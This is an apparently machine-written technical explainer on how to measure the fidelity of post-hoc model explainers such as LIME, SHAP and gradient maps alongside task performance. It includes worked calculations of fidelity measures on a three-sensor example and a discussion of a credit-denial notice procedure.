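# Explainer fidelity and task performance as measures for debugging, tuning and selecting models

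## Explainers, fidelity and task performance

Fidelity and task performance help developers find and correct faults in a machine-learning model and choose between versions of it. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Task performance is how well the model does its job.

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To build one that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal", a developer collects X-rays that a doctor has labelled. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs match most of the labels. Because a large model can memorise those labels, the developer tests it on labelled X-rays kept out of training. The percentage it classifies correctly, called held-out accuracy, is a common measure of task performance. Mamun,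 Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, trained a network for this task that reached 82%.

That figure doesn't show how the network arrived at its answers. To find out, a developer can apply a post-hoc explainer, a method that takes a trained model and produces an explanation of one output or of how the model works in general. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, call the model that makes the predictions the task model, to distinguish it from the explanation that accompanies it. A deep network with millions of parameters needs an explainer, but a task model as simple as a decision tree with four branches can serve as its own explanation.

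### What the main explainers output

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, returns a short list of features with a weight on each. In their example, a model predicts flu for a patient. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For a photograph, the features are patches of the image. LIME alters the input many times (each alteration is a perturbation), records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and is meant to hold only near the original input. Removing a patch from a photograph means replacing it with a baseline value, for which Ribeiro and colleagues used plain grey.

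*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives every feature a number, and the numbers have a fixed total. If a model puts the average patient's risk at 10% and this patient's at 40%, SHAP divides the 30-point difference between age, blood pressure and the other features. Some shares may be negative, but they add up to 30. The effect of one feature can depend on which others the model already has, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be added. For most models the exact average takes too long to compute, so the software estimates it. An explanation with one number per feature is called an attribution. An explainer that only picks out the important features, without giving them numbers, produces a rationale.

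Gradient maps are attributions for images. Each map is the same size as the input image and is bright at the pixels where a small change would most alter the model's score for a given class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early version called a saliency map. Later variants include Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap from one of the network's last layers, and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often black, to the real image. Mamun and colleagues describe both variants, along with LIME and SHAP, in their 2026 review.

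*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV, a method that works with concepts because people seldom think in pixels. The user defines a concept by collecting pictures of it, sometimes as few as 30. TCAV then gives one score for the concept and a whole class, unlike a saliency map, which describes a single picture. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" would mean that, for 90% of zebra pictures, moving the network's internal state slightly in the direction of stripes raises its score for zebra.

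An explainer can also relate a prediction to the training data. The method in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) ranks training examples by their effect on one prediction. It estimates, without retraining the model, how the prediction would change if a given example had been missing. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains what the sign of each score means. The model would be less confident in its prediction without an example that has a positive score, and more confident without one that has a negative score.

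### Accuracy, fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

Accuracy, fidelity, plausibility and usefulness are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how well the model matches the world, or at least the labels. Fidelity is how well the explanation matches the model. Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the explanation. Usefulness is whether people do something better with the explanation than without it.

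Markus and colleagues divide fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, into completeness and soundness. A complete explanation contains enough to work out the model's output for a given input, and a sound one is true of the model. An explanation simpler than the model cannot be both for every input. For that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for treating fidelity as a matter of degree, and Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, a match with the model's behaviour close to the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats fidelity as a form of accuracy, which makes sense only for a definite claim about the model. A heatmap is therefore neither faithful nor unfaithful if its maker never specified what the bright areas mean.

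*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether an observer who has the explanation predicts the model's output on related inputs better than one who lacks it. An explanation's simulatability is how well someone can use it to make such predictions. An explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong. If a network calls a healthy lung diseased because of a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful explanation identifies the stamp as the reason.

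An explanation can be plausible without having any fidelity to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then attaches a reason to each of a model's decisions. Its reasons will sound human regardless of what the model did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same worry about a newer method, which describes in words what goes on inside a language model. For example, the description "deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but could still be false of the model.

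An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented explainer. It highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights more and do better at their task, although none of the highlighted words affected the model's decision. The opposite also occurs in practice. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports algorithmically correct technical explanations that end users could not understand. Markus and colleagues add that usefulness depends on the user's expertise and reason for asking, so an explanation that helps a developer may not help a patient.

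### How fidelity and performance combine

An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows two of the four possible combinations in a single model. They trained image classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In one training set the caption always named the right object, while in others a random word replaced it some or all of the time. A classifier could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers tested each one on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high, so the classifiers were using the picture.

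TCAV gave the picture a high score for cabs, which agrees with that test. Because the explanation has high fidelity and the model performs well, the developer can confirm that the model works for the right reason and leave that part of it alone.

Saliency maps of the same classifiers misled people. Fifty online workers saw maps from two gradient methods and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the model. Across the three classes, they correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For cabs, whose captions were always correct, the workers thought the caption mattered more. A developer who drew the same conclusion would have tried to fix a fault the model did not have, which is the harm low fidelity does when performance is good. The experiment measured what people took from the maps, so part of the error may come from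 how people read the maps rather than from the maps themselves.

Debugging is possible when an explainer has high fidelity to a model that performs badly. Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use. At level 1, they were also high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, and the model often did grade level 1 cases as level 2. A doctor who saw the scores wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. Unlike with the captions, nobody knew how the model really worked, so the evidence for fidelity is that the scores fit its mistakes.

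When fidelity is low and performance is bad, the fault can stay hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. If the model relied on the format of the court's file number but the explanation listed previous convictions, nothing in the explanation would prompt the judge to object. The format would be a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Jacovi and Goldberg call a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide spurious correlations and the use of evidence that does not support the answer.

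A strange explanation may result from a faulty model or a faulty explainer. A sensible explanation doesn't guarantee a sound model, because the explainer may fail to show the model's faults. Developers need separate evidence of the explainer's fidelity to distinguish these cases.

### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Held-out accuracy often would not reveal that the courtroom model is faulty, because the held-out data usually come from the same collection as the training data and have the same defects.

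One such defect is leakage, which is information in the data that gives the answer away and will be missing or meaningless in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. A model that exploits the number scores well on both but fails on new patients. This fault is very hard to find in the raw data or the predictions, but easy to find in an explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons. Perlich, Melville and colleagues describe such a case first-hand in *Breast Cancer Identification*. They won the KDD Cup 2008, a contest on the early detection of breast cancer, and the predictive information they found in the patient identifier comes first in their list of what mattered most to their solution. An identifier has no medical bearing on a tumour, so that information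 could only come from how someone put the dataset together. Leakage is common in published science too. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* includes a running list, which in May 2024 held 41 papers from 30 fields that had found such errors, affecting 648 papers in all.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Mamun and colleagues describe a system that recognises a wearer's activity from two motion sensors. If one sensor later fails, or the device switches it off to save power, accuracy can fall drastically, and testing on held-out recordings made with both sensors running would not reveal this. Ribeiro and colleagues found a related weakness in a classifier of newsgroup posts that had 94% held-out accuracy but relied on words from the message headers.

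A third problem, which can arise even with clean, representative data, is that the metric may differ from the real goal. A website that recommends articles can measure how well a model predicts clicks, but its owners want readers to come back next month. Using features typical of "clickbait" improves the predictions but may make readers less likely to return. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a practitioner who sees such features in the explanations may reasonably choose the less accurate model.

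In all these cases, the explanation helps only if someone who knows the field recognises the problem in it. Markus and colleagues stress that explanations cannot guarantee that a model is robust or fair, and they also recommend extensive validation on outside data. Testing the model on another hospital's patients is a more direct check for distribution shift than examining an explanation.

### Where the pairing comes from

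*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, visualisation and human-computer interaction, and sorted the goals of explainable systems by type of user. Model tuning and selection is a goal of data experts, such as medical or security analysts, who use models without knowing the technical details of the algorithms. Model debugging is a goal of AI experts, who design the models.

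The survey classifies model performance under human-AI task performance, because in many of the studies it cites a person used explanations to improve a model, such as when end users corrected an email classifier. The survey classifies explainer fidelity as a computational measure, which can be tested through simulated experiments, sanity checks and comparisons between explainers. Few researchers seem to have used both measures together at the time. In the survey's digest of 42 sample papers, those on tuning, selection or debugging measured task performance, and none is marked for computational measures.

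The reason for keeping people out of the fidelity test comes from *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017). Herman separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the reader. Users trust and understand a model better when it fits what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, at some point they start to rate explanations more highly for matching the mistake. Researchers then publish and imitate the explainers with the best ratings, and the bias grows. Mohseni and colleagues report a narrower version of the argument, about a preference for simplified explanations, and use it to argue for computational tests.

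Herman's paper is a position paper with no experiment, but the results of the caption study fit its argument. Workers in that study were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Jacovi and Goldberg reach the same rule with a shorter argument. They reason that people who could judge fidelity by looking at an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

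One remedy Herman proposes is to work in two steps, for example by first fitting a decision tree 40 levels deep that follows the model closely, and then cutting it to 10 levels for the reader. The developer can measure fidelity at the first step without any human subjects. Mohseni and colleagues recommend a similar order of work, in which a team checks the model and the fidelity of its explainer before it tests anything on users, since an error at that stage spreads to every later result. In their own case study, a fake-news detector for ordinary readers, the steps overlapped. The team knowingly gave up some fidelity to make the display clearer by filtering out features with very low attribution scores, so a fidelity score for the unfiltered attributions would not describe what those readers saw.

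## How to compute a fidelity score

To compute most fidelity scores, a developer changes the input, records how the model's output responds, and compares the response with the explanation. The details vary widely. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, which cover fidelity and other qualities such as brevity and consistency. The best-known fidelity measures apply to attributions and rationales for a single prediction, and a developer can compute all of them in five steps.

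### The five steps

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a machine is about to fail. Two temperature sensors sit side by side and give the readings x1 and x2, and a third sensor gives a vibration reading, x3. For each sensor, 0 is normal and 1 is a strong warning. The model's output is

s = 0.1 + 0.6 max(x1, x2) + 0.2 x3

where max(x1, x2) is the higher of the two temperatures. One hot sensor therefore raises the output as much as two. All three sensors now read 1, so the output is 0.9, and the developer wants to test some explanations of it.

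The developer first chooses which output to explain. A classifier gives every class a score, so the developer picks one class, usually the predicted one, and tracks its score even when altering the input changes the predicted class. The developer also needs to choose a scale, because a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is tiny as a probability but roughly doubles the odds. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, the developer must also decide whether a rise or a fall in the prediction counts as evidence for the explanation.

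The second step is to decide how to remove a feature. A text classifier can read a sentence with a word deleted, but most models need a value for every input, so the developer substitutes a baseline value. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, list three options: an input for which the model's output is close to zero, the average of the training data, or values that a generative model fills in. The baseline can also be a meaningful point of comparison. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* analyses a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. The baseline there is the profile of an approved applicant, so the explanation describes how the refused applicant differs from that profile. For the machine, the natural baseline is 0, a normal reading.

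The developer must also decide what counts as a feature, because certain features cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches of a photograph cannot explain that label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

The third step is to perturb the input by removing one feature at a time, random groups of features, or the features in order of importance. For images, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) suggests removing whole squares, because the pixels around a single missing pixel still contain most of its information.

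The fourth step is to run the model on each altered input and record the output. With three features, there are only seven non-empty sets to remove, so the developer can try them all. With twenty features there are more than a million, so developers use a random sample.

The last step is to compare the recorded outputs with the explanation. The measures differ most at this step, because the same explanation can imply several things about the model. *Navigating Disagreement* sorts eight common measures by whether they test the size of the score changes, the model's dependence on the named features, or the support those features give when the others are removed.

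Two attributions for the machine show the differences. The first uses Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. Whichever temperature reading is added first raises the output by 0.6, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets 0.3. Vibration always adds 0.2, so the Shapley attribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). The second attribution gives each reading the drop in output when the developer removes only that reading. Removing one temperature reading changes nothing because the other is still at 1, so this one-at-a-time attribution is (0, 0, 0.2).

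For any set of features, the drop implied by an attribution is the sum of the values it assigns to them. The table compares these sums with the actual drops.

| Readings removed | Output | Actual drop | Shapley sum | One-at-a-time sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x1, x2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
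| x2, x3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

### Measures of predicted score changes

LIME has a fidelity measure built in, because it fits its surrogate by minimising the disagreement with the model. Ribeiro and colleagues define the disagreement as

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features z keeps. The model's output is f(z), and the surrogate's is g(z′). The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Errors close to the original input therefore count most, and a lower loss means higher fidelity.

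The size of this loss depends on how much the model's output varies, so a raw value is hard to read. R squared corrects for that:

R² = 1 − (weighted squared error of the surrogate) / (weighted squared error of a constant equal to the mean output)

An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the constant. If the developer gives all eight combinations of kept and removed readings equal weight, the best surrogate for the machine is 0.25 + 0.3 x1 + 0.3 x2 + 0.2 x3. It misses every output by 0.15, so its average squared error is 0.0225. The constant's is 0.0775, so R² is 1 − 0.0225/0.0775, or about 0.71. No weighted sum can do better, because the effect of one temperature reading depends on the other.

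The kernel width affects both the explanation and its score. With σ = 1 and straight-line distance, the surrogate's weights become about 0.16, 0.16 and 0.20, so vibration ranks first instead of last. The average error falls to 0.014, but R² also falls, to 0.57, because the outputs vary less close to the original input. R² values are comparable only between surrogates tested on the same samples, weighted the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating fidelity on the samples LIME has already drawn and showing the estimate to the user, but fresh samples give a fairer test because the surrogate was fitted to the old ones.

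Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to any attribution:

infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²

In the formula, I is the perturbation, the amount by which each feature changes, and φ is the attribution. The product φ · I multiplies each feature's attribution by its change and adds up the results, which gives the predicted drop. The rest of the formula is the actual drop. A lower score is better. The formula treats φ as an effect per unit of change, like a gradient. SHAP values already include the size of the change, so the developer adds up the SHAP values of the removed features instead. The two calculations agree in the machine example because every removed reading changes by exactly 1.

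Over all seven removals, the Shapley attribution is wrong by 0.3 for four sets and exact for three. Its infidelity is 4 × 0.3² / 7 = 0.36/7, or about 0.051. The one-at-a-time attribution is exact for five sets and wrong by 0.6 for the two that contain both temperature readings. Its infidelity is 2 × 0.6² / 7 = 0.72/7, or about 0.103, so the Shapley attribution is better.

If the developer removes only one reading at a time, the ranking reverses. The Shapley attribution scores (0.3² + 0.3² + 0²) / 3 = 0.06, and the one-at-a-time attribution scores 0, which is perfect. This happens because x1 and x2 can stand in for each other, so removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 0.6. No fixed pair of numbers can match both results. The Shapley attribution is wrong when only one of the two readings is missing because it splits their joint effect between them, and the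 one-at-a-time attribution leaves that effect out.

Yeh and colleagues proved that such reversals follow from the definition, because each choice of perturbations has its own best attribution. The one-at-a-time attribution is best when single features are set to zero, the gradient is best for very small changes to single features, and Shapley values are best under a particular weighting of the possible sets. When all seven sets count equally, the best attribution for the machine is (0.225, 0.225, 0.125), which still has an infidelity of 0.032. Most of the Shapley score of 0.051 is therefore unavoidable for any explanation of this form, but a developer could not tell this from the score alone.

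Faithfulness correlation ignores the exact size of the drops and checks only whether they rise and fall with the attribution. Bhatt and colleagues fix a number of features, draw random sets of that size, and compute

correlation between (sum of φ over the set) and (s(x) − s(x with the set at baseline))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For single readings, the Shapley sums are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, while the actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.2. The larger sums go with the smaller drops, so the correlation is −1. The one-at-a-time attribution scores 1. For pairs of readings, the Shapley attribution scores 1 and the one-at-a-time attribution scores −1. Three sets are far too few for a real evaluation, but the example shows how much the score can depend on the size of the set. Bhatt and colleagues also caution that the estimate may be inaccurate when the developer samples only some of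 the possible sets.

### Measures of dependence on the named features

A rationale has no numbers to compare with a drop, so its measures need only the direction of the change. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define comprehensiveness as the drop in the predicted class's probability when the developer deletes the rationale R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

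A higher score is better, and a negative score means that removing the words that supposedly explained the prediction made the model more confident. In the machine example, the rationale {x3} (vibration) scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and {x1} scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Vibration is therefore the better one-feature rationale, although a hot sensor can add three times as much to the output.

An attribution becomes a rationale once the developer keeps only its highest-ranked features. That requires a cut-off, and one way to avoid choosing it is to remove the features one after another and average the results. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, did this for heatmaps of images, replacing small square regions with random pixel values from the most important region to the least. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve,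 or AOPC:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ (s(x) − s(x after k removals)), for k = 0 to L

L is the number of removals, and a higher AOPC is better. The Shapley attribution ranks the two temperature readings first, in either order, so the drops are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and AOPC is 1.4/4 = 0.35. The one-at-a-time attribution ranks vibration first, so the drops are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and AOPC is 0.30.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, plot the remaining score instead of the drop and measure the area under that curve (AUC). A lower deletion AUC is better, because a good ranking makes the score fall early. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and straight lines join the points, the machine's deletion AUC is 0.57 for the Shapley order and 0.63 for the other. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean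 that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model no longer detects the bird at all. This interpretation assumes that the score falls suddenly from 1 to 0, but a gradual decline can have the same area.

The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, uses noise in place of removal. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, add random noise to the k highest-ranked features and average the size of the change:

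PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ has noise in the top k features

A higher score is better, and the reported score combines the results for several values of k. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a rise in the output counts as much as a fall, whereas a rise lowers comprehensiveness and AOPC.

Noise can also produce a different ranking from removal. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05, PGI is 0.012 for x1 and 0.008 for x3, so a temperature reading now ranks above vibration. Both temperatures start at 1, so any increase in x1 raises the maximum, while setting x1 to 0 leaves the maximum unchanged. Both rankings are correct, because adding noise tests what happens if a sensor's reading fluctuates slightly, while removal tests what happens if it returns to normal.

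### Measures of retained support

Sufficiency reverses the test. DeYoung and colleagues keep only the rationale, remove everything else, and measure how much of the score is lost:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because a small loss means that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. For {x1}, the output is 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. For {x3}, the output is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The temperature reading, {x1}, therefore has the better score, whereas comprehensiveness gave the opposite result. Redundancy is again the cause, because a single hot sensor can support most of the prediction by itself, but the model does not need that particular sensor.

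Which of the two results is useful depends on what the engineer wants to know. Vibration is the reading that would have to return to normal for the alarm to weaken, while a hot sensor was enough to trigger most of the alarm. *Navigating Disagreement* proves, using one model with four features, that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each pick a different explanation as the best of three, so the choice of measure should be justified by how the explanation will be used.

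The insertion curve extends sufficiency to a whole ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image, restore the pixels from most to least important, and measure the area under the curve (AUC) of the model's score. A higher AUC is better. If the machine starts from the baseline, the Shapley order gives outputs of 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 and an insertion AUC of 0.63, while the one-at-a-time order gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 and an AUC of 0.57.

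Agarwal and colleagues pair PGI with PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features:

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ has noise in every feature outside the top k

A lower PGU is better, because changing features that do not matter should not change the output. If we used the baseline value of 0 instead of noise, PGU for the machine would equal sufficiency, which is 0.2 for {x1} and 0.6 for {x3}.

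### What to report with a score

An AOPC score of 0.30 means almost nothing without the settings used to compute it, the most important of which is the baseline value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 photographs and computed deletion scores with many baselines, including constant colours, added noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods depended so heavily on the baseline that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

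Picard and colleagues also proved that the problem arises in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose one feature has weight 2 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 3. Setting each to zero in turn changes the output by 2 and 3, so the second matters more. Adding the same noise to each instead changes the output in proportion to its weight, so the first matters more. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, such as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, are therefore optimal when features are set to zero, and plain gradient maps are optimal when noise is added. Neither result shows that one method describes the model better in general.

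For measures that use noise, the report should give the noise's type and width. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) tests PGI on a model with two features that outputs 1 if the first is above zero and 0 otherwise, so only the first feature matters. At the input (2, 2), normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 almost never pushes the first feature below zero, so both features get a PGI of almost 0. With a standard deviation of 2, the first feature's PGI rises to about 0.16. Widening the noise is not a reliable fix on its own, because the paper found PGI unstable even with wide noise.

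The number of features removed can determine which explanation scores higher. If the developer stops after one removal, the machine's AOPC is 0.10 for the one-at-a-time order and 0 for the Shapley order, the reverse of the ranking after three removals. Likewise, vibration is the most comprehensive single reading, but the most comprehensive pair is the two temperatures, with a drop of 0.6. DeYoung and colleagues either set the length of the rationale to the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset, or average the scores after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

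An average over many inputs also needs a measure of spread, because an explainer may work well for most inputs and fail for a few important ones. Agarwal and colleagues report a standard error over 1,000 test inputs, which rounds to 0.00 for PGI. But a standard error measures how precisely they know the average, not how much individual inputs differ. Multiplying it by the square root of 1,000, about 32, gives the standard deviation. A standard error just under 0.005 would therefore allow a standard deviation of almost 0.16, about twice the best average PGI on the HELOC credit dataset (0.076). Percentiles or a histogram would show the spread directly. It can also help to compute the average separately for each group. On an income dataset, Agarwal and colleagues found that the PGU of some explainers differed between men and women, most of all for SHAP and for gradients multiplied by the input.

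Finally, a score needs to be compared with that of a random explanation. The average AOPC over all six possible orders of the machine's readings is 0.30. The one-at-a-time attribution also scores 0.30, so by this measure it is no better than ordering the features at random.

Comparing explainers with random scores also changes how one reads real results. DeYoung and colleagues scored explanations of a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.187, but that was more than three times the 0.058 for random scores. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word, had a sufficiency of 0.583. This was worse than the 0.487 for random scores, since lower sufficiency is better. On the two tasks where the model's own F1 score, a measure of classification performance,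 was below 0.5, no explainer beat random scores by more than 0.05 in comprehensiveness.

DeYoung and colleagues conclude that models which do badly at their task tend to have poor rankings of words. If so, a low fidelity score may partly reflect low task performance, and a developer would learn little from comparing explainers on a weak model. The evidence is thin because the two tasks it comes from also had by far the longest documents, and the researchers had to use an older type of word representation for them, so poor performance may not be the cause.

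Scoring many random explanations takes time. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) presents a faster method, which uses the explanation's reversed ranking to estimate where its score lies among all possible scores. For the machine, reversing the Shapley order lowers AOPC from 0.35 to 0.30, and reversing the one-at-a-time order raises it from 0.30 to 0.35. The increase suggests a problem with the one-at-a-time order, since a useful ranking should score higher than its reverse.

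### Toolkits

Developers rarely need to program these measures. Quantus, a toolkit by Anna Hedström and colleagues, has the widest choice. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explainability for models that combine several types of data, lists six groups of measures in Quantus: fidelity, robustness to small input changes, localisation of the evidence in the right part of an image, complexity, response to randomising the model, and agreement with formal axioms. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) counts nine fidelity measures in Quantus, compared with two in IBM's AIX360 and one in Captum, a library that mainly produces explanations. Quantus accepts the output of any explainer that gives each feature a number. It also includes the method from *Evaluate with the Inverse*.

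Even ready-made fidelity measures need some care. Pereira and colleagues used two from Quantus to test LIME, SHAP and a one-at-a-time method on 32 tabular datasets. One of them, Selectivity, removes features in order of importance, but the Quantus version takes images as input, so they had to reshape each row of a table to make the software treat every column as a pixel. Lower scores are better for Selectivity, while higher scores are better for the other measure, Faithfulness Estimate, so averaging the two would give a meaningless number.

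OpenXAI, from Agarwal and colleagues, covers less but comes with more of the experiment ready to run. Its first release handles only tabular data and includes seven real datasets, a synthetic data generator, trained models, six explainers and a random explainer for comparison. Of its eleven measures, PGI and PGU test fidelity by perturbation, three test stability, and six compare an attribution with a known correct answer, for example by calculating the share of top features they have in common.

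A model may not use the features that determine the labels, so scoring its explanations against those features can be misleading. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A model could use C and D and still be very accurate, and a faithful explanation that named C and D would be marked wrong. To prevent this, their data generator makes the features independent within well-separated clusters, so any accurate model has to use the intended ones.

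Logistic regression has one coefficient per feature, and these coefficients can serve as the correct answer. On HELOC, plain gradients matched them perfectly, but this was guaranteed because the gradient of a logistic regression is always proportional to its coefficients. LIME shared 91% of the top features and SHAP shared 20%, not far above the 15% for random explanations. SHAP also barely beat random explanations on PGI, with 0.045 against 0.039. SHAP's numbers depend on how far each value lies from a reference as well as on the coefficient, so its low scores show that it measures something different from the gradient. They are weak evidence that it describes the model badly.

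## How to choose a fidelity measure and check that it works

In the example of the machine with three sensors, vibration was the best one-feature rationale by comprehensiveness, and a temperature reading was best by sufficiency. A developer who meets such a conflict needs a reason to prefer one measure. They also need evidence that the measure works, because some measures give good scores to explanations unrelated to the model.

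### What the explanation claims

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega propose a way to choose a fidelity measure. They break a measure down into three choices: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which altered inputs to use to test that claim, and how to combine the results into one score.

Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, both test whether the score falls when the named features are missing, but they alter the inputs differently. Infidelity is more demanding because it tests whether the score falls by a particular amount.

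An explanation seldom makes clear which claim to test. If an explainer highlights the word "dreadful" in a film review, a reader could conclude that the classifier needed the word to make its prediction, or that the word alone would have been enough. An attribution is even more ambiguous, because its numbers could be predicted score changes, a ranking, or just a way to pick out the top few features.

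Two measures can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Their disagreement shows an error only if they measure the same property. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures they analysed mostly measure different properties. All eight judge an explanation by the model's output scores, but they test different statements about those scores.

So developers should write down the claim they want to test before computing anything. Comprehensiveness suits someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's stamp, because it tests whether the prediction depends on the stamp. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could run with fewer sensors is closer to asking about sufficiency. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration similarly propose a report card for explainers in medical devices that describes the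 explainer's audience, task and model before giving any scores.

### What a setting can decide: credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a case where the law requires fidelity. A US lender that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

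The Wells Fargo procedure for writing such notices first groups related features into factors, so that several measures of credit history become one factor. It then divides the difference in score between the refused applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, using Shapley values. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices of a given length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would, so they can examine it as if it were a fidelity measure.

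The setting largely justifies using a reference profile just above the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. The legal support for this choice is only partial. One example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but another uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure permits a profile just above the threshold, but the bank's own illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

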